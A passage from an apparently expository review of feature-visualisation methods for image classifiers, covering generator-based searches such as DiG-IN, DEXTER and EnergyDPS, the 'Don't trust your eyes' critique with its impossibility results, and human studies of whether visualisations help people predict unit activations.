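To confirm the suspected pattern in photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million images by how strongly they activated it and inspected the highest-ranked ones. They found 179 photographs without a freight car that four different classifiers all labelled "freight car". Graffiti alone can therefore be enough for several networks to predict that class. These photographs do not show how often graffiti misleads the networks, because the researchers kept only images that all four had misclassified.

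They also collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, this time requiring only two of the four classifiers to be wrong. To score a network, they measured how often it gives a real example of the class a higher class probability than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged 0.850. The same architecture averaged 0.917 after earlier training on a larger version of ImageNet, in which bird feeders and some other spurious features have their own classes. The adversarially trained network scored 0.630, but they had used its activations to help select the photographs, which probably lowered its score.

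### Adding and removing the sand

Augustin and colleagues cite the graffiti result and use DiG-IN to test other suspected features. They edit a photograph to raise or lower a spurious unit's activation while penalising changes to the object. This resembles a counterfactual edit, except that the search targets the unit's activation instead of the classifier's answer.

One of Singla and Feizi's spurious units for "fiddler crab" responds to sand. In one photograph, raising the unit's activation added sand and increased the probability of "fiddler crab" from 93% to 99%. Lowering it removed the sand and reduced the probability to 4%. In all six published examples, the probability started at 86% or more and fell to 34% or less when the search lowered the activation.

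Another unit had the same "spurious" label for "gondola", but lowering it left the probability at 87% or more in five of six photographs. The label was evidently a poor guide to how much the answer depended on the feature. For "bee", raising a spurious unit lowered the probability in five of six photographs instead of increasing it, presumably because the edits also changed other units.

Singla and Feizi's pixel search activated the sand unit more strongly than DiG-IN did (9.76 compared with 5.74 for the same photograph). However, the pixel search covered the image with artificial patterns, and the probability of "fiddler crab" dropped to zero. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that activating the unit made the classifier less likely to predict the class.

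Augustin and colleagues tested for harmful features by editing photographs of other classes. Adding a jet of water to a photograph of a grey whale raised the probability of "fireboat" from 0% to 97%. Changing the surface of the water around a fireboat raised the probability of "great white shark" from 2% to 29%, although no part of a shark appeared. The photographs of graffiti are stronger evidence than these edited images, because a generator might change more than the visible feature.

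DiG-IN also depends on what Stable Diffusion can draw. Its pictures for one unit showed Stable Diffusion's usual trouble with hands and feet, which could matter for classes such as tench and harmonica. When the researchers tried to turn another breed of spaniel into a clumber, Stable Diffusion drew a person because it did not associate the name with a dog.

### Searching for words

Someone still has to recognise what DiG-IN's pictures have in common. A search for a text prompt could produce a description directly. *Diffexplainer* (2024) optimises a soft prompt t, a list of vectors that takes the place of words in the input to the text encoder:

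maximise over t: s(G(t)).

The prompt is usually unreadable because the vectors need not match any words. *DEXTER* restricts the search to real words. It starts with a sentence containing blanks, and BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills them in. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence and the classifier scores the picture. The gradient then passes back through all three networks to a list of vectors in front of the sentence. These vectors influence the words BERT fills in.

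Picking a word is a discrete choice with no useful gradient. DEXTER therefore adds random noise to BERT's word scores, picks the highest-scoring word, and computes the gradient from a smooth approximation of this choice. The gradient was still too weak after passing through so many layers, so DEXTER adds a second loss term that rewards BERT for repeating the words that have given the best average results so far.

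The DEXTER paper tested its method on 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, 15 labelled with spurious features and 15 with core ones. It generated 100 pictures per class from each kind of prompt and counted how many activated the class.

| Prompt | 15 classes with spurious features | 15 classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
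| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER without the second loss term | 15.5 | 8.1 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

When Stable Diffusion drew a class from its name (first row), the classifier recognised the picture half as often for the classes with spurious features as for the others. These pictures may have lacked the surroundings that the classifier relies on, though Stable Diffusion may also have misunderstood some of the names. DEXTER's prompts raised the count by 20 for these classes and by only 1.5 for the others, as one would expect if the prompts supplied the missing surroundings.

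The test counts successful pictures and does not check whether the words name the spurious feature. Results varied greatly between classes, with standard deviations of 31 for DEXTER and 39 for the class names, so a difference of 20 over 15 classes is uncertain. The comparison with DiffExplainer used captions, which may lose much of what its soft prompts contain.

### Asking a language model to describe the bias

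DEXTER produces a written report on a classifier's biases. It generates 50 pictures of a class, a vision-language model captions each one, and another copy of the model turns the captions into the report. The researchers tried this on two classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on equal numbers of men and women in each age group, and the other on photographs in which men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older ones.

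Participants rated the reports on the biased classifier 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the two age groups, and those on the balanced classifier 3.89 and 3.88. But the researchers had told them about the biases in advance, which makes an accurate-sounding report more convincing. A harder test would be to withhold this information and have people identify from the reports which classifier had learned from the unbalanced photographs.

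The balanced classifier is still a useful control because Stable Diffusion might draw more men than women in their twenties whatever the classifier responds to, which would affect the reports for both classifiers. A consistent difference between the reports would have to come from the classifiers. The researchers also added the most prominent feature in each report to the image prompt and found that the activation rose, so the language model had not simply invented these features.

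DEXTER's words also helped repair a classifier of blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training photographs were men, and after ordinary training the classifier was only 47.7% accurate on the worst-performing group. The researchers used DEXTER's words to sort the photographs into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on all of them. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.3%, close to the 90.0% they report for retraining with the true group labels. The words were evidently useful for dividing the data, although they may not describe everything the classifier relied on.

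*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients by having language models criticise and rewrite the prompt after each picture, using only the classifier's probability for the target class. On the same 30 classes, the resulting words were more similar to the class names than DEXTER's (for a ResNet50, 0.64 compared with 0.47). For a dog sled, "sled" would score higher than "snow" on this measure, so finding a spurious feature would not raise the score.

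*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to name single units. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures guides the next proposal. The language model's proposals beat the starting vocabulary of ImageNet labels for a quarter of the units. Across ordinary images, though, the correlation between a unit's activation and the image's similarity to the unit's label averaged only about 0.05.

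### The distribution behind the pictures

All these methods look for images that activate a unit strongly and still look natural. Zhou and colleagues make this aim precise with the formula behind the earlier example of dogs in snow, where s(x) now stands for the activation. To derive it, they choose the distribution q that reaches an average activation of at least m with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from natural images p,

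KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

If natural images fall short of m, the best q has an average activation of exactly m. The probabilities must also add up to 1. Introducing a multiplier for each of these conditions, β and μ, and setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − β s(x) − μ = 0,

and therefore

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) · exp(μ − 1).

The last factor is the same for every image and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)). A higher required activation m means a larger β.

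Suppose there are only three types of image, with activations of 0, 2 and 4. At β = 1, the formula multiplies their natural probabilities by 1, 7.4 and 54.6, which gives 0.90, 0.67 and 0.55. Dividing these by their sum, 2.11, gives the probabilities in the table. The threshold column shows the probabilities when a researcher keeps only images with an activation of at least 2, as in a dataset search.

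| Image type | Activation s | Natural p | Threshold | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.426 | 0.025 |
| Uncommon | 2 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.138 |
| Rare | 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.259 | 0.837 |
| Average activation | | 0.22 | 2.20 | 1.66 | 3.62 |

Nine in ten of the images that pass the threshold only just meet it. The formula reaches the same average activation of 2.20 at a β of about 1.2, with probabilities of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. This distribution is closer to the natural one, with a divergence of 1.51 compared with 2.30 for the threshold. It also changes smoothly with β, whereas raising the threshold from just below 2 to just above 2 would remove all the uncommon images at once.

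A feature can be common in the pictures only because of p, as with the dogs in snow, so its frequency needs a baseline. The natural baseline is the share of snowy pictures among the dogs that the generator draws without the classifier. The share among all the generator's pictures would be misleading, because snow could become more common simply because there are more dogs.

### Extreme images and the limits of a prompt

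Pixel optimisation finds the single most likely image under such a distribution instead of sampling from it. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the highest point of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), in which the penalty R acts as the prior. Because images have so many pixels, the most likely image can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every real sequence has around 600 heads.

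A prompt search has a different limit, because it can reach only the distributions that some prompt produces. If no wording separates the uncommon images in the table from the rare ones, and the best prompt therefore produces both in their natural ratio of nine to one, the average activation cannot exceed 2.20, although the formula reaches 3.62 at β = 2. Zhou and colleagues expect this limit to matter less for classes, which usually have names, than for units inside a network, which may respond to something hard to put into words.

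They place *Diffexplainer* and DEXTER in the same category, but the limit is looser for soft prompts, which can take values between those of actual words. It is looser still for DiG-IN, which also changes the starting code and adjusts the text encodings at each step. But DiG-IN maximises its objective, so its pictures show extreme cases rather than the full range of images that activate a unit.

### A hundred features of DINOv3

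Zhou and colleagues tested their approach on DINOv3, a large vision model whose internal features other programs can use for many tasks. A single unit in such a network can respond to several unrelated things, as the AlexNet "face detector" did. They therefore visualised features from a sparse autoencoder, which tries to separate these responses. It turns a layer's activations x into a new list of numbers, keeps only the k largest, and rebuilds the activations from them:

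z = Top-k(x W_E + b_E), x̂ = z W_D + b_D.

If k is 2, the list (0.1, 3, 0.4, 2) becomes (0, 3, 0, 2). Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to bring x̂ close to x. Each position in z is a feature, and ideally it responds to only one thing. The version used for DINOv3 also uses neighbouring positions in the image to compute the list.

Their method, EnergyDPS, needs no prompt. It guides each denoising step much as the decoder of Shirahama and colleagues does, but towards higher activation of the feature instead of a match with a photograph. A larger β gives stronger guidance. Repeating the process with different noise gives approximate samples from q, so the pictures can vary in ways that have little effect on the feature's activation.

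The researchers compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen, strongly active features. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.2, 16.5 and 15.3 respectively. Raters who did not know which method had made the pictures saw four at a time, described what they had in common, and scored how clear the common element was from 1 to 4. The four human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. Two AI models using the same scale also rated EnergyDPS highest.

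Matching the activations makes this a fairer comparison than choosing the best-looking pictures. But the scale gave higher scores to clear and informative images, which a generator trained on photographs is likely to produce whatever the feature is. Nobody knew the correct description of a feature, so the raters could agree on something the generator had added. Their descriptions were only slightly more alike for EnergyDPS than for DiffExplainer (a variance of 0.251 compared with 0.264). Researchers could also test whether people can use the descriptions to predict which new photographs activate the feature.

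In another experiment, the researchers guided the pictures towards both a feature and a fixed text prompt. As they increased the prompt's influence, the content changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore activate the same feature about equally. Adding a class score to the search for a unit could similarly change the picture without showing more accurately what the unit responds to.

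Zhou and colleagues also warn that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses. For example, suppose we add a fourth type of image to the formula, an artificial texture with an activation of 12 and a natural probability of one in a trillion. At β = 2, it would make up less than 0.1% of the pictures, even though it activates the feature three times as strongly as any other type. MACO's pictures often had artificial-looking fine patterns, and the raters found them hard to interpret. But they activated DINOv3's features as strongly as EnergyDPS's pictures did.

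## Whether unaltered networks treat visualisations like photographs

Two pictures can activate a unit equally strongly, as MACO's and EnergyDPS's did, while producing very different activations in the layers before it. If a visualisation of a tench is to explain how a classifier recognises photographs of tench, it should activate those layers in a similar way to the photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They also proved that even a perfect visualisation can guarantee little about the rest of a unit's behaviour. In a separate experiment, they showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show unrelated pictures while hardly changing its accuracy.

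### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues used Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, for the test. They visualised units in its last layer because each stands for a known class. They made the pictures using the Fourier method with random transformations.

If the network has some channels that respond to paws and others that respond to wings, photographs of cats should activate the paw channels, and so should a good visualisation of the cat class. The researchers recorded all the activations in a layer for two images and computed their Spearman correlation. This measure replaces each activation with its rank and is 1 if the two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then put the results on a common scale:

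similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between two photographs of different classes. If these are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the similarity is 0.1. A value of 1 means the network treats the visualisation like another photograph of its class, and 0 means the network treats the visualisation like a photograph of a different class.

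Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, photographs of a class were no more similar to its visualisations than to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third, where some increase was almost inevitable because the search had maximised a unit in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

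### Possible reasons for the mismatch

Early layers respond mainly to edges and colours, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful visualisation might differ from photographs in those layers. They are more concerned that the mismatch continues into layers that respond to parts of objects.

The scale is also less precise where the class of a photograph makes little difference to the activations. If r_same is 0.22 and r_diff is 0.20, a change of 0.01 in r_vis moves the similarity by 0.5. The researchers smoothed the curve and excluded layers where the two averages were less than 0.01 apart, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

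Another possible reason is the layout of the pictures. Each correlation compares activations position by position, across as many as 802,816 activations in the largest layer. Photographs often show one animal near the middle, while a pixel search tends to repeat parts of the animal all over the image. Two images that activate the same channels in different places can therefore have a low correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

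A reviewer suggested that visualisations might fail the test only because they differ from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than visualisations and photographs did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore cannot explain the result. They acknowledge that visualisations may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO, but that would also make them a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

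They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The experiment supports this for one network and one way of making the pictures, but it does not show that the features in a visualisation are irrelevant to photographs. A tench picture might activate the channels for scales that also matter in photographs of tench, along with thousands of unrelated values. The correlation counts all these values equally, so it could be close to 0 even if the scales matter. A more direct test would be to switch off the channels that the picture activates most and check whether the network still recognises real tench.

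### Units that never respond to a training photograph

Geirhos and colleagues built some of their altered networks with silent units, whose activation is zero for every training image. An ordinary network could also contain such a unit, and the unit's visualisation might look normal.

For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, s − 5), where s measures how striped an image is, and no training photograph has an s above 4. The unit outputs 0 for all of them, even those of zebras, so removing it would not change any answers on the training set. But a search that tries to increase s itself could raise it to 20 and produce a clear picture of stripes. A researcher who saw only that picture would probably call the unit a stripe detector.

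The picture correctly shows what would activate the unit, but it doesn't establish that the unit detects this when the network classifies photographs. A unit that is silent on the training set might still respond to some other photograph. Active units can have a milder version of the same problem. Xiao and Kreiman's generated image activated CaffeNet's goldfish unit far more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did, so it shows the unit at an activation level that photographs may never produce. Printing each unit's highest activation on real photographs next to its visualisation would make silent units obvious.

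### What even a perfect visualisation leaves unknown

Geirhos and colleagues then considered an ideal case. Let f be a unit's activation as a function of an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perfect search finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and reports both values, whereas visualisations usually show only the highest.

The researchers say that someone understands f if they can use this information to predict f(x) for any other image x. They consider three standards: predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it to within a chosen margin, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A prediction method has to work for every image, so its error is the largest it makes on any image.

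Predicting the midpoint between the minimum and maximum for every image requires no insight and is never wrong by more than half the range. Without further knowledge of f, no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because the two extremes don't restrict where the other values fall between them.

A case with a single input is enough to prove this. Take the functions

f₁(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 · max(0, x − 0.5),

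f₂(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 · max(0, x − 0.5).

f₁ and f₂ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. Their visualisations are identical, so any method must make the same prediction for both. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0.01 and f₂ is 0.99, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. Replacing 0.01 and 0.99 with values closer to 0 and 1 brings this lower bound as close to half the range as desired. The prediction also fails to meet the weakest standard for one of the functions, because f₁(0.5) is closer to the minimum and f₂(0.5) is closer to the maximum.

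Both functions always increase and consist of two straight pieces, and a tiny neural network can compute either. Knowing any of these facts about f therefore does not help. Nor does knowing that training succeeded perfectly, because each function is the best fit for some set of training data. The table shows what the researchers proved for other kinds of function.

| What is known about f | Can f(x) be predicted closely? | Can one tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
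|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It always increases, or consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is convex (never curves downwards) | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps slightly, since it might reduce the worst-case error from half the range to a quarter, but no further. A limit on the slope can help more. Suppose f again rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If the slope can be as high as 2, f(0.5) can be anything from 0 to 1. A limit of 1.2 confines it to between 0.4 and 0.6, and a limit of 1 forces f to be a straight line. Ordinary classifiers have slopes far above such limits, since changes too small to see can alter a logit greatly. Adversarially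 trained networks are less sensitive to such changes, so their visualisations may be somewhat more informative.

The toy rules about dogs and snow show why a linear function of several inputs is still a problem. Rule A (dog + 2·snow) and rule B (2·dog + snow) both have a minimum of 0 when neither feature is present and a maximum of 3 when both are. But a dog without snow scores 1 under A, closer to the minimum, and 2 under B, closer to the maximum. The proof in *Don't trust your eyes* wrongly treats rules with their minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable, but this error does not affect the answers in the table.

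Geirhos and colleagues point out that a penalty on large values can make linear rules recoverable. Subtracting dog² + snow² from the score moves the peak for rule A to half a dog in full snow, and the peak for rule B to a full dog in half as much snow. The four-pixel classifier's preferred input under such a penalty was likewise proportional to its weights. In a deep network, though, the effective weights change from image to image, so one picture cannot show them all.

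These are worst-case results. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces functions as awkward as f₁ and f₂, although they note that their examples are simple enough for a network to learn. People can sometimes use visualisations to predict activations better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem. It only rules out a guarantee of correct predictions, because for any unit that someone predicts correctly, there is a possible unit with the same visualisation that they would get wrong.

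The theorem also applies only to inferences from the extremes. Anyone who has the network can run it on other images, and a single measurement at x = 0.5 distinguishes f₁ from f₂.

### Recommendations and later replies

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisation a useful tool and hope that their criticism will lead to more reliable versions. In their slides for *Don't trust your eyes*, they recommend it for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also advise combining visualisations with photographs and other methods, and warn against using them to audit a network that someone else has trained.

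For the longer term, they suggest building networks with more restricted structures, such as units that behave more linearly. As a first test, they ran a visualisation search from photographs that strongly activated each of 84 units and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient changed direction less over the first few steps were easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability). But a different measure of linearity, taken over the whole search, showed no relationship with interpretability, and the researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

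*Feature Accentuation* replies directly to the layer-by-layer test. The researchers took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and exaggerated whatever in each photograph activated its own class. They then compared the resulting activations with those of other photographs of the class. Conventional visualisations again matched poorly. With a moderate penalty for moving away from the original photograph, the exaggerated images matched photographs of the class even better than those photographs matched one another. Without the penalty, the images became more like conventional visualisations, even though they too started from photographs.

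Part of this success follows from the design, because the starting photograph already belonged to the class and the penalty kept the activations at an early layer close to the original ones. An image can also score higher than real photographs by being more typical of the class. Suppose that half the variation in each photograph's activations is common to the class and the other half is peculiar to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the common half has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. An unusually high score therefore may not show why the classifier chose the class.

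Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with other methods by plotting the activations of ResNet50's penultimate layer for photographs and visualisations of five dog breeds. The Fourier pictures all fell at nearly the same point, far from any photograph, whereas VITAL's fell in the middle of the right breeds. VITAL should do well here because it matches its pictures to the activations of real photographs. DeepInversion's pictures also fell among the right breeds, although it was hard to see a dog in them. A picture can therefore produce activations like a photograph's in a late layer without looking like a photograph.

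### Which results apply to generators

Geirhos and colleagues tested only pictures made by a pixel search. Generators trained on photographs produce more natural edges, colours and layouts, so their pictures would probably score higher, at least in the early layers. The random generator that Despraz and colleagues trained against VGG-16 might do no better than a pixel search, since its pictures had unrealistic colours and repeated patterns.

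A high score would be harder to interpret, however. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs show every cow on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass the test, although the unit does not respond to the cow. A generator could easily produce this picture if it had learned from similar photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats Fel and colleagues' case for weak priors. But weak priors tend to produce pictures that fail the test, while a strong prior could produce one that passes because of details the classifier ignores.

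A fairer test would include pictures of the same class that the generator produces without guidance from the classifier. If these score just as high, the result reflects the generator's realism and not what the classifier added. *Feature Accentuation* used another helpful control, replacing more and more of the classifier's weights with random numbers. The exaggerated features changed and eventually disappeared. If a generator still produced a convincing bird for a randomised classifier, the bird would have to come from the generator.

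A generator might be unable to draw anything that activates a silent unit, and that failure would be a useful warning. If it succeeded, a realistic picture could make the unit's supposed function even more convincing than an artificial-looking one would.

The impossibility results apply to generators however realistic their pictures are. A search through codes maximises f(G(z)), which is another function, and f₁ and f₂ work just as well with z in place of x. The search also doesn't show how the classifier responds to photographs that the generator cannot draw. Sampling many images, as Zhou and colleagues do, gives more values of the function, but predicting its value for a new photograph still requires an assumption about how it behaves between the samples.

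## Whether people can predict a network from its visualisations

The impossibility results rule out guarantees, but people might still predict how ordinary units respond well in practice. Researchers can measure this by showing someone a unit's visualisations, asking them to predict its response to a new image, and running the network to check the prediction. Ratings can't be checked this way. Neither the people who rated the DINOv3 pictures nor those who named StylEx's attributes had to predict what the network would do.

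### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested pictures made with the Fourier method for channels in GoogLeNet. On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

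In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks each answered one main trial per channel under each of three conditions. With 45 channels, that made 1,350 trials. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. The synthetic images clearly helped, but participants made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.

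A second experiment had 23 participants, 80 channels and 160 main trials per person. With the same 18 reference images per trial, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, it was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did not do significantly better than the 13 participants without expertise.

Photographs were not better for every channel. In the first experiment, for the channel that was hardest with synthetic images, only four of the ten participants answered correctly using those images, while nine did using photographs. The result was reversed for the channel that was hardest with photographs.

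### Why photographs help so much

According to the study's project page, participants are choosing which of the two new photographs looks more like the strongly activating images. Photographs have an advantage as examples because they share lighting, layouts and backgrounds with the new photographs. With a synthetic image, participants first have to work out what a repeated, oddly coloured pattern would look like in an ordinary scene.

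The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search early to match the photographs' activations, the synthetic images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable, so matching the activations would not have made them more useful.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues respond that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. This justifies testing with photographs, but a correct choice does not show that a participant knew what the channel responds to.

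Suppose a channel responds only to snow, but the photographs that activate it most all show dogs in snow. Someone who sees them might conclude that the channel responds to dogs. If the choice is then between a new photograph of a dog in snow and one of a pizza, this person still chooses correctly. They get the same score as someone who has seen a synthetic image of nothing but snow and understands the channel better.

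One of the main arguments for synthetic images is that they can separate features that usually occur together. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of them a unit responds to. A search that changes the image freely might draw only the eyes. Asking people to choose between two very different photographs would rarely reveal this benefit.

### Covering part of a photograph

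Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested causal understanding more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly, which meant judging which square hid less of what the unit responds to. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

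The researchers tested 18 of the GoogLeNet channels from the earlier study, using ten photographs for each. They recruited 323 people online and collected more than 12,000 trials. The main analysis used 7,350 trials, including attention checks, from 250 online participants and two of the researchers. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference image. The mixed set had five photographs and four synthetic images. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the area that activated the channel most.

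| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Online participants did significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but the four kinds did not differ significantly from one another. With synthetic images, accuracy was 17 points above chance, compared with 10 points without any reference images.

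Simple rules that ignore the unit did about as well as people who saw no reference images. Choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. Choosing the copy that hid less of what people tend to look at was right 61% of the time, but choosing the copy whose square was further from the centre was right only 49% of the time.

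The online participants were probably not just careless. In its appendix, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports a separate experiment that repeated the earlier task, choosing between two different photographs, with 260 people. Accuracy was 84% with photographs as references and 65% with synthetic images. Online participants could therefore make good use of photographs, but the 19-point advantage disappeared when both options were copies of the same photograph, as one would expect if much of the advantage came from overall similarity.

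Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.14 among people with synthetic images, 0.33 among people with photographs and 0.28 among people with no reference images. Synthetic images may have led different people to different ideas about the same unit.

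A better pixel search can improve the results. Fel and colleagues gave the covering task to 174 people, using class units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People gave significantly more correct answers with MACO's pictures than with the Fourier method's, which were not significantly better than no pictures. The experiment did not test photographs, so it does not show whether MACO's pictures help more than photographs do.

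### Whether covering can separate eyes from faces

Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes rather than the whole face could do better on the covering task. If one square covered the eyes and the other the muzzle, this person would choose the copy with visible eyes. Someone who thought the unit responded to faces in general might have to guess.

But the researchers tried every position for the square and kept the two that left the unit's activation lowest and highest, rather than choosing positions that would separate such explanations. Suppose a dog's eyes contribute 8 to the activation, the rest of its face 2 and the grass around it 0. Covering the eyes leaves 2, covering the muzzle leaves at least 8, and covering the grass leaves 10. The procedure therefore keeps the copy with the eyes covered and the copy with the grass covered. Both people choose the copy with the grass covered,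 so the person with the more precise explanation again scores no higher.

The squares were also large, each 40% as wide as the image and about 16% of its area, so a square over the eyes could hide most of a face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit the precision of the test.

Some trials may also have been too hard for any reference images to help much. Accuracy was only 66% even with the blurred photographs, which showed participants which area mattered most in similar images, and participants generally did better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit. The equal scores are good evidence that synthetic images gave no large advantage in finding the important area of a photograph, but weaker evidence about whether synthetic images can separate features within that area.

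A more direct test would take an image containing two features that usually occur together and cover a different one in each of two copies. The squares would need to match the size of the features, and the researchers would have to check that the unit responds clearly more to one copy than to the other. If synthetic images separate features better than photographs do, people should predict the unit's response better with them on these trials.

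### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

The early experiments used only GoogLeNet, and larger networks might have units that are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They returned to the task of choosing between two different photographs and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, covering 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed all quality checks.

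With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% by chance. Most differences between networks were not significant, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the ordinary vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven networks tested with both. The researchers did not test synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

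Researchers had developed the Fourier method largely on GoogLeNet, so it might have worked less well on other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the pictures for each network. Synthetic images worked significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but not as well as photographs.

The researchers then made the choice harder for two networks by using less extreme photographs from both ends of a unit's activations. Those at the high end came from the 99th percentile, so they still activated the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not necessarily remain easy. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and for the ordinary ResNet-50 it fell close to chance with synthetic images.

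This result is consistent with the example of the functions f₁ and f₂, whose values in between can't be inferred from their extremes. It also limits what we can conclude from the 82% and 92% in the first study. People can often recognise what activates a channel most strongly without being able to rank less extreme photographs, which are far more common.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found no benefit from more capable networks. Participants had to predict where in a new image a feature would respond, or describe what it represented. Sparse autoencoders had extracted the features from six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. The four foundation models, including DINOv3 and CLIP, were consistently harder to interpret than ordinary classifiers of the same size. The location task could in principle distinguish an eye from a whole face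 without making anyone choose two squares, but this experiment compared networks, not kinds of visualisation.

### Prediction with pictures from trained generators

The experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann, Fel and their colleagues used synthetic images made by searching over pixel values, so their accuracy figures do not apply to pictures from trained generators.

Görgün and colleagues came somewhat closer with VITAL, which uses reference photographs but no generator. In their study, 58 people rated how well the pictures matched a class name or photographs that activated a unit. They also described class pictures in their own words without seeing the class name. VITAL did better than the other methods on all three tasks. The descriptions are a useful test of whether people can recognise the class, but someone can recognise a tench without knowing which parts of the picture the network relies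 on.

People would probably choose correctly between two photographs more often with pictures from trained generators than with pictures from pixel searches, because the generators' pictures look more like the photographs. But some of that gain could come from details that the generator adds. If it added a dog to the picture for the unit that responds only to snow, the picture would look more like the correct photograph. People could then choose more accurately but get the wrong idea about the unit.

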